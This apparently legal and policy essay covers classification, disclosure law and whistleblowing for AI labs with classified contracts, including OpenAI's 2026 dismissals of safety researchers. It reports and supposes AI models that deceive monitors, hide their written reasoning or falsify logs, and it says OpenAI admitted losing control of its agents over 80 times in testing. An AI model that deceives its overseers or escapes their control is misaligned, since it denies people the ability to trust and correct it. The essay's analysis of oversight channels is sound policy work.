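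The lab also plans a report on its new model, with a paragraph about a classified test of the model's hacking skills. If the paragraph repeats or paraphrases a classified result, it is classified too, even if the lab rounds a number or leaves out the name of the target. The lab could write that a government agency tested the model and that the lab strengthened its safeguards afterwards, but even this needs approval if the test was part of the classified contract. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 similarly mentioned the company's partnership with the NNSA without giving the results of the agency's tests.

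Changes in such paragraphs from one model to the next can reveal information. If the lab wrote "the government found no serious concern" about three models and then dropped the sentence for the fourth, readers would infer that the government had found one. The lab would do better to agree on standard wording with the agency at the start.

The third document announces 40 new jobs and a contract worth up to $150 million to adapt the model for analyzing satellite images. All of this falls within the exceptions if the subject is unclassified and the agency has not objected. The press office would need approval to add the network's name or a general's praise for the model's accuracy.

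A stock prospectus is more difficult because securities law requires a company to tell investors what matters to the value of its shares, while the limits on disclosure in § 117.15(h)(8) expressly apply to reports to stockholders and similar material. The exceptions cover much of what investors want, including the contract's total value. But if the lab expected to lose the contract because the model was failing on the Secret network, that reason might be classified. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 171 bars information classified under an executive order from a prospectus and requires a statement from the agency concerned in its place. The lab could not write that the work was going well, but once the agency had approved the wording, it could still warn that it might lose a major contract.

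### Disputing a classification

If the lab thinks the paragraph on hacking should not be marked Secret, it first raises this with the contracting agency. If that fails, it submits a formal written challenge in which it identifies the issue, gives its reasons and recommends a correction. After 60 days without a written answer, it can ask DCSA for help. After 120 days without a response, it can appeal through ISOO to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies. The government may not punish the lab for bringing the challenge.

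The lab must protect the paragraph throughout the process, at the higher of its present and proposed levels. Four months is long enough that the model might be obsolete before the panel takes up the appeal. The process is therefore more useful for correcting an agency's guidance, which will govern the lab's later reports, than for getting one report published.

Challenges to the classification of Restricted Data follow a separate process. Someone with access can take a challenge directly to the Energy Department's classification director at any time, and the department also decides the final appeal. Members of the public can propose that the department declassify information, but they may have to describe it without having seen it.

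Winning does not always mean the lab can publish. Under § 117.15, declassified information still needs approval before public release.

### Leaked secrets and training data

Under § 117.13(g), a contractor must keep protecting classified information even after it appears in the press or online, until the contracting agency advises otherwise. If an employee downloads the leaked material, the contractor must also notify DCSA so that DCSA can decide how to clean it up.

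This rule is harder to follow when software collects files in bulk than when one person downloads one file. Frontier labs train their models on enormous amounts of text from the web, some of which may come from leaked documents. Paragraph (g) does not mention automated collection. If a cleared lab finds a leaked Secret report in its training data, the cautious course is to isolate the file and call DCSA. It is unclear whether the lab would also have to do something about a model already trained on the file, and a lab would be wise to ask DCSA before the situation arises.

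Under § 1045.65 of the eCFR text, a person with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy or classification of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. If a blogger posts what looks like a bomb design from a chatbot, an uncleared physicist can call it nonsense, but a lab researcher with access to Restricted Data cannot, even if it is nonsense, because her denial would help readers narrow down the truth. A lab that gets its best nuclear expert cleared therefore can't have that person comment in some public debates.

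### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

AI companies subject to federal secrecy rules now also face state laws that require disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Under California's law, those risks include a model giving expert-level help with a nuclear weapon. The law also requires large developers to summarize their assessments of these risks when they release a new frontier model.

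Redaction rules reduce the conflict with classification. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's act, which was amended to be close to California's, has a similar allowance.

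The California section that allows redactions also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so redacting classified results is not always enough. Suppose the lab's own tests find that its model gives little help with nuclear weapons, but a classified government test finds that it gives a great deal. Publishing only the lab's own result would probably mislead readers. The lab should say that it is withholding a government assessment, but that statement may need approval under § 117.15(h)(8). If the agency refused, the lab could make no claim about nuclear risk, or delay the release until it had fixed the problem.

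In California, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California's redaction clause covers documents a developer publishes under § 22757.12, but incident reports fall under the next section. California keeps these reports confidential, but that does not entitle the state officials who read them to see classified information.

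The lab can often satisfy both the federal government and California. If its model deceived the people monitoring it on the Secret network and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the lab would report the incident to DCSA immediately and in full. It would give California the date, a short, plain account of the deception and the reason it qualifies as an incident, without naming the network or the task. If even this limited report contained classified information, federal law would prevail.

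SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could matter more than the redaction clause, because a contract can bar a developer from disclosing unclassified information. Zhang and Henderson argue more broadly that the Atomic Energy Act may already prevent states from regulating nuclear information. They were writing about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it mostly requires companies to describe how they manage risk and lets them omit secrets.

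### Secrecy by agreement under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The same section separately calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

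| | Classified benchmark | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the secrecy | Classification by officials | Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and the White House's choice not to publish |
| Who needs a clearance | Anyone who sees the classified material | Nobody, unless officials share classified results |
| Who can lift it | An official with authority to declassify | The parties, or the White House for the framework itself |
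| Way to dispute it | The formal challenge process, for a cleared contractor | Negotiation, or declining to take part |

A lab cannot publish a classified score that the NSA gives it, whatever its contract says. But joining the framework does not classify the lab's own tests of the same model, and only a promise the lab had made could require it to keep them secret. The order lists nondisclosure among the conditions on the government's access to models, so at least some of those nondisclosure terms probably protect the companies. The order also rules out requiring a license to publish or release a model.

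The agreement may restrict openness inside a lab more than a facility clearance does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who uses it. Part 117 imposes none of these limits on an unclassified model. A lab with no clearance could accept them by joining the agreement.

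Outsiders cannot check that account against the document. The White House planned to give details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), although the order does not require it to keep the framework private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had still not released the document it finalized in August. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

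The criticism has come from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only tech companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach, according to Fortune (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

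Publishing the framework would not make the classified half public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this half has a different weakness because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centers that already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. This seems sensible because it would add a second opinion without making the test questions public.

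### Whether withholding hides warnings

The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear findings. Someone trying to build a bomb could learn from a published failure which model to use and perhaps which question to ask. Even praise for a model's accuracy would confirm that its answer was right. A software company can fix a flaw before describing it, but weapons information stays dangerous because the physics doesn't change. Secrecy also made the cooperation possible, since the NNSA is unlikely to have shared its indicators with a company that planned to publish them.

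Companies withhold some information for weaker reasons. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It left out information that could help attackers, but also proprietary information and preliminary analyses. Anthropic could withhold all of this without an official classifying it. Readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

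Secrecy may keep warnings from people outside the arrangement. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said "we wouldn't know" about harmful capabilities that companies might be building or testing under the White House framework. The public also can't judge whether the government's benchmarks are any good. If the NNSA found that Claude 3 Sonnet could fill in a missing step in a weapon design, a company about to release the weights of a similar model should have heard about it first, because it could never take them back. Anthropic's plan to share its findings with other organizations might have ensured this, but a small developer with no government contacts could easily have been left out.

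Separating a test's verdict from its details would reduce much of the disagreement. The NNSA could keep its questions and Claude's answers secret and still publish which version it tested, whether it found a serious problem, and whether Anthropic fixed it. A bad verdict on a model still in use might attract people who want to misuse it, so the agency could withhold the verdict until the company had fixed or withdrawn the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, so a one-line verdict on that model would give an attacker very little now, and others could use it to judge how seriously to take the risk.

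## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026: internal openness and raising an alarm

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that talking to safety researchers outside OpenAI had been part of their work. Neither side has mentioned classified information, and press reports do not link the dismissals to classified contracts. But the dispute is about who may be told that a model is dangerous, and the rules on that are much stricter for classified information than for a company's own secrets.

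### Three dismissals and several explanations

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

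When The Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures." A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no details (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

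The three researchers describe different situations. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says he tried to follow the company's policies, which OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

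OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI or being the source of an article in The Information about a design that might make new models harder to monitor. The setting is weak evidence of a leak because deleted messages can't show what anyone wrote, although an employer could reasonably ask why staff used it for work.

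OpenAI fired the researchers about a week before the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging its conference room. The Free Press Journal incorrectly places the dismissals after the arrest. No published evidence connects the two cases.

The claim that contact with METR contributed to the dismissals rests on Korbak's account. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. METR had already published its report in late August, so firing Korbak could not have suppressed it. The three worried more about METR's future access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and the researchers feared that the company would use their case as a reason to reduce it.

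OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He says it fired him over a memo he had shared with outside researchers, and *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses his case. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. They asked AI companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company has the power to agree to this only for its own secrets, not the government's.

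### Who may receive classified information

The eCFR text of § 117.15(h) sets separate conditions for each kind of recipient.

| Recipient | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The lab's employees | A clearance at the right level, and a need-to-know for work essential to a classified contract |
| A subcontractor | A facility clearance at the same level or higher, a need-to-know for the contract, and approved storage if it takes material away |
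| A parent or subsidiary | The same conditions, with clearances for both companies |
| Another federal agency | Specific authorization from the agency that controls the classification |
| A foreign person | A provision in the contract, and written authorization from that agency |
| Another contractor | A contract or other government purpose that the disclosure serves; some contracts also require the agency's permission |
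| The lab's trial lawyers, or a court | Authorization or instructions from the responsible agency |

Suppose the example lab's model, running on the Secret network, starts to leave steps out of its written reasoning, and an engineer on the contract notices. She can tell a cleared colleague on the safety team only if he needs the information for the contract. If the contract covers only adapting the model to military data, the lab would have to argue that finding the cause of this fault is essential to that work. It probably is, but the lab could avoid the argument by writing safety investigations into the contract and getting several safety researchers cleared at the start.

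She cannot tell an uncleared director anything classified, even if he chairs the board. Each member of a safety committee would likewise need a clearance to hear it. If only one of four members has one, the other three would have to vote on the advice of a colleague who cannot give them her reasons. A cleared member must also have a need-to-know, and it would be wise to agree with the contracting agency beforehand that overseeing the model's safety counts as one.

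METR would need its own facility clearance to hear the details. The lab could sponsor it as a subcontractor, but only if outside evaluation is part of the contract, and the clearance would take months. Even within the government, the lab would need the Defense Department's authorization to share that department's secrets with the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. Briefing the UK AI Security Institute would require both a provision in the contract and written authorization.

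In a secure room, a METR evaluator with the employee-like access Altman promised would have to follow the security rules of the company she was evaluating. Under § 117.16, the host's security procedures govern when one contractor's employees work temporarily at another contractor's site. A contractor may not require government staff who oversee a program at its site to give up control of their notes and reports. The section contains no such protection for private evaluators, so METR would need to get one in its contract.

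Researchers from several cleared labs could still discuss a classified fault together, but a government agency would have to authorize the meeting and approve the location, the announcement and every attendee. The meeting would take place at a government site or a cleared facility, and the speakers could not hand out copies of their classified slides. Any notes on the classified talks would also be classified. These conditions make sense for an annual workshop, but they would badly slow the close and extensive communication with outsiders that, according to the researchers' letter, Korbak's and Balesni's work depended on.

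### How the three cases would have changed

If Korbak's discussions with METR had included classified information, his instructions from OpenAI would not have been enough to justify them. METR would have needed its own clearance, and he would have had to confirm that its staff were eligible before sharing the information. Using Signal on a personal phone would have been a breach whether or not the messages disappeared.

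Balesni's habit of removing sensitive details would not have protected him, because a paraphrase of classified information is still classified. The agency would also have had to approve even an unclassified account of work on the contract.

Wang's accident would have been more serious for OpenAI than for her. If an executive's ordinary email account contained a classified message, someone had put classified information on an unapproved system, and the company would have had to begin an inquiry at once. Wang's report within minutes would have been the correct response, and any question of blame would have started with the sender.

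The three could also have lost their clearances, because OpenAI would have had to send DCSA any adverse information about them. But an employee who is about to lose a clearance gets a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing, a process that can restore the clearance but not the job. By contrast, the three complain that OpenAI never put allegations about a board-level memo to them, even though colleagues were discussing those allegations.

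The researchers also wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, their colleagues can only guess what is allowed. Part 117 is much stricter, but employees can read its rules in advance. A lab could give its staff similar certainty about its own secrets, without adopting the same restrictions, by publishing a list of the outside groups they may work with and the subjects they may discuss.

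### Separate rooms, networks and teams

To do classified work in its own building, the example lab would need a closed area that staff enter without their phones, and computers with no connection to its ordinary network. Engineers could bring in a new version of the model fairly easily, but taking an error log out would be harder because someone would first have to check it for classified content. An engineer who wanted help from an uncleared colleague would try to reproduce the fault outside with invented data, but the colleague could not see a fault that appeared only with the real data.

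The same separation would apply to monitoring. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors, run on a replay of the Hugging Face attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. If the attack had happened on a Secret network, only cleared people could have run the replay or checked OpenAI's claim.

Labs have published little about how such barriers affect their research. The best-known evidence is from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that the Army had not told staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant how the bomb worked. Officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and kept less than that in any one place, but they did not know that a much smaller amount becomes dangerous in water. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos saw workers moving uranium in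 solution and realized the risk. Feynman then went to explain the physics, and the plant's engineers redesigned their process.

He also described a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations without knowing what they were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman thought their new understanding explained much of the speedup, though they had also changed how they ran the machines.

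These are one man's recollections, told decades later for an audience that enjoyed his stories. But the Oak Ridge episode shows how secrecy can hide a danger from the people closest to it. An AI lab could make the same mistake if only its cleared engineers knew how the military used a model and only its uncleared researchers knew how the model tended to fail.

Los Alamos also shows the risk of openness. Oppenheimer had persuaded the Army to let scientists inside the fence talk to each other fairly freely. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Compartments might have limited what he learned, although he worked on the central problem and would have known a great deal anyway. For an AI lab, the practical compromise is to keep the cleared group small but include people who trained the model and people who study its failures.

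### The nondisclosure agreement and *Snepp*

Before receiving access to classified information, every employee signs Standard Form 312 (SF 312), an agreement with the government, not the lab. The employee promises never to give classified information to anyone without either verifying that the government has authorized that person to receive it or getting written permission from the responsible agency. Employees who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an official before disclosing it. They must return classified material when the government asks or when the job ends. They also sign over to the government any money they earn from an unauthorized disclosure.

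The promise in SF 312 lasts for life unless the government releases the employee in writing. A lab, by contrast, can relax its own confidentiality agreement if staff or legislators object. Altman could promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, as 20 House Democrats asked him to do on October 29, but he could not release any employee from SF 312.

SF 312 does not require signers to submit everything they write for review, so a lab researcher with only Secret access could post an essay on AI policy without asking the government, provided it had nothing to do with the classified contract. The separate agreement for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires signers to submit any writing that contains or seems to contain SCI, or that describes related activities, and the agency has 30 working days to respond. A colleague with SCI access would therefore have to submit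 the same essay if it touched on intelligence work.

The leading case on such agreements is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency before publication, but he published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without doing so. The government did not claim that the book revealed classified information, but the Supreme Court let it take all his profits because he had broken the agreement and the agency's trust. Three justices dissented. The reasoning would probably extend to a lab employee who signed a similar agreement, so a researcher could lose the earnings from a memoir that revealed no classified information.

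A person who willfully gives national defense information to someone not entitled to it can be imprisoned for up to ten years under 18 U.S.C. 793, part of the Espionage Act. Other laws cover communications intelligence, nuclear information and taking classified documents home. The Espionage Act has no exception for a person who meant to warn the public, and courts have not created one. Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor, sent a news site a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

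By contrast, a researcher who leaks a lab's unclassified safety findings could be fired, sued and, in some cases, prosecuted for stealing trade secrets. The Espionage Act could apply only if the findings related to national defense and the government was protecting them.

### Where a cleared employee can take a warning

The engineer whose model hides its reasoning would normally start with her manager and the facility security officer. If they ignored her, she could go to the contracting agency or call a federal hotline. Section 117.7(j) describes the hotlines as an alternative to the company's own channels, mainly for security problems with contracts and programs. The Defense Department's hotline is part of the office of its inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside the department. The hotline also takes complaints about dangers to public safety. It can receive classified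 complaints over secure networks, but not through its public web form.

She could also go to Congress. SF 312 expressly preserves existing rights to communicate with Congress and inspectors general. Members of Congress do not go through the clearance process, but their staff do, so she would need to arrange a secure conversation with people who could lawfully hear the details.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees of intelligence agency contractors a formal way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The employee first reports it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee can contact the committees directly, after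 giving notice and getting instructions for doing so securely.

An urgent concern can be a serious problem with an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. If an engineer reported that a model had falsified its logs, her report would probably qualify. If she argued that no model is reliable enough to choose targets, officials could treat her complaint as a policy disagreement. Many of the most serious warnings about AI combine a specific failure with a view about policy, so she would do well to describe the failure first.

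### Protection from reprisals

Several laws may protect her, depending on which agency the lab is working for and who punishes her.

| Law | Who it covers | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Employees of defense contractors, cleared or not | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, and company staff who handle misconduct |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Contractor employees at most intelligence agencies | Senior intelligence officials, inspectors general and the intelligence committees |
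| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | People whose clearance an agency acts against, including contractors' employees | Agency leaders, inspectors general, and Congress through set procedures |
| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |
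| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Employees, former employees and independent contractors in AI | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and managers |

None of the protections in the table covers a disclosure to the press or to a private evaluator. If Korbak lost his job over his contact with METR, they would offer him little help unless he had raised the same dangers with managers or the government. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives. That might bring him closer to qualifying for protection under SB 53, but he would still have to show that he had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and that the report contributed to his dismissal.

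The defense contractor law, section 4701, gives an ordinary employee the strongest protection. She can complain to the inspector general within three years and, if she gets no relief within 210 days, sue and ask for a jury. The law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as misconduct on a defense contract, and it does not require a clearance. A researcher at the example lab who works only on the public chatbot might therefore gain some protection from her employer's defense contract.

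Section 4701 excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities, or about things a contractor's employee discovered while working for such an agency. Those fall under section 3234, which leaves enforcement to the president and gives the employee no right to sue. An engineer who reports the same fault on two contracts might therefore be able to seek a jury trial over one report but only file an administrative complaint over the other. Congress extended section 3234 to contractors' employees in January 2018, almost five years after Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, leaked National Security Agency documents.

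The third law, section 3341(j), covers government retaliation through a security clearance. An employee has 90 days to appeal to the agency, and a panel of inspectors general can later review the case and recommend a remedy. The law does not let her challenge the merits of the decision in court, which is consistent with the Supreme Court's deference in *Egan*.

A lab could get around that protection without any official acting in bad faith. It could take the engineer off the contract, which would end her need-to-know and so her access. It could also send DCSA an adverse information report about her debts or drinking. The report might be accurate, and *Becker v. Philco* would probably protect the company from a defamation suit even if the report were inaccurate. DCSA might then suspend her access for ordinary reasons. She could argue under section 4701 that the report was a reprisal, but she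 would have to prove why the company filed it.

She might also struggle to explain her case to a lawyer, because SF 312 bars her from sharing classified facts with one whom the government has not authorized to hear them. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and some claims cannot proceed without that evidence. In *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a CIA officer's race discrimination suit for this reason.

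SB 53 helps less with classified work than its wording suggests. It lets covered employees report to federal authorities, so a cleared engineer could take a classified warning to an authorized federal official, but she could not give the same details to California's attorney general. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it might not include a warning that the military was using a model lawfully but recklessly. The law covers only some lab employees. An engineer who tunes models for customers and has no responsibility for safety incidents may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reported a violation of law.

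Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would cover many people whom SB 53 omits, but it would not authorize an uncleared regulator to receive classified information.

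### Reaching officials and warning the public

The best argument for cleared channels is that they lead to people with the power to act. A contracting officer can stop work or refuse a new version of the model, and an inspector general can demand documents. A public warning about a fault in the military's copy of the model could show an enemy how to exploit it before anyone fixes it, and an engineer who knows only one contract is poorly placed to judge that danger.

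Warnings made only inside a company sometimes fail. The House Democrats' letter to Altman cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An outside official with the power to stop the tests might have listened more carefully, but OpenAI's employees had no such official to call.

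The cleared channels sometimes work even against the wishes of senior officials. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but the inspector general told the committees it existed, and the White House released it within weeks. Complaints by SpaceX's security staff about Elon Musk's reporting have had less visible effect. No findings appear to be public, and the president fired the inspector general whose office was reviewing the complaints.

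Those who distrust such channels point out that the official who receives a warning may be the customer who wants the model in service. Classification also keeps the engineer from warning others who could use the information. If the example lab sells the same model to hospitals, an uncleared colleague on that project may need to know about the fault as much as the Defense Department does. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Government officials would share that decision for classified incidents, but the public would have no more say in it.

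California's experience suggests that even a determined official may learn little without help from insiders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all its incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's employees could lawfully tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger in those tests, but if the tests had taken place on a Secret network, they would need federal permission to describe them to him.

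Cleared channels are therefore adequate for a fault that exists only in the military's version of a model, provided the inspector general is independent, but much less adequate for a fault in the model everyone uses. For a fault in the shared model, the example lab should agree with the Defense Department before the contract starts on how quickly an official will review an unclassified warning and who can approve one over a weekend. The warning might say only that a certain version can conceal its reasoning and that users should not rely on its logs. The safety team could then test the public model for the same fault without learning what the military was doing when the engineer noticed it.
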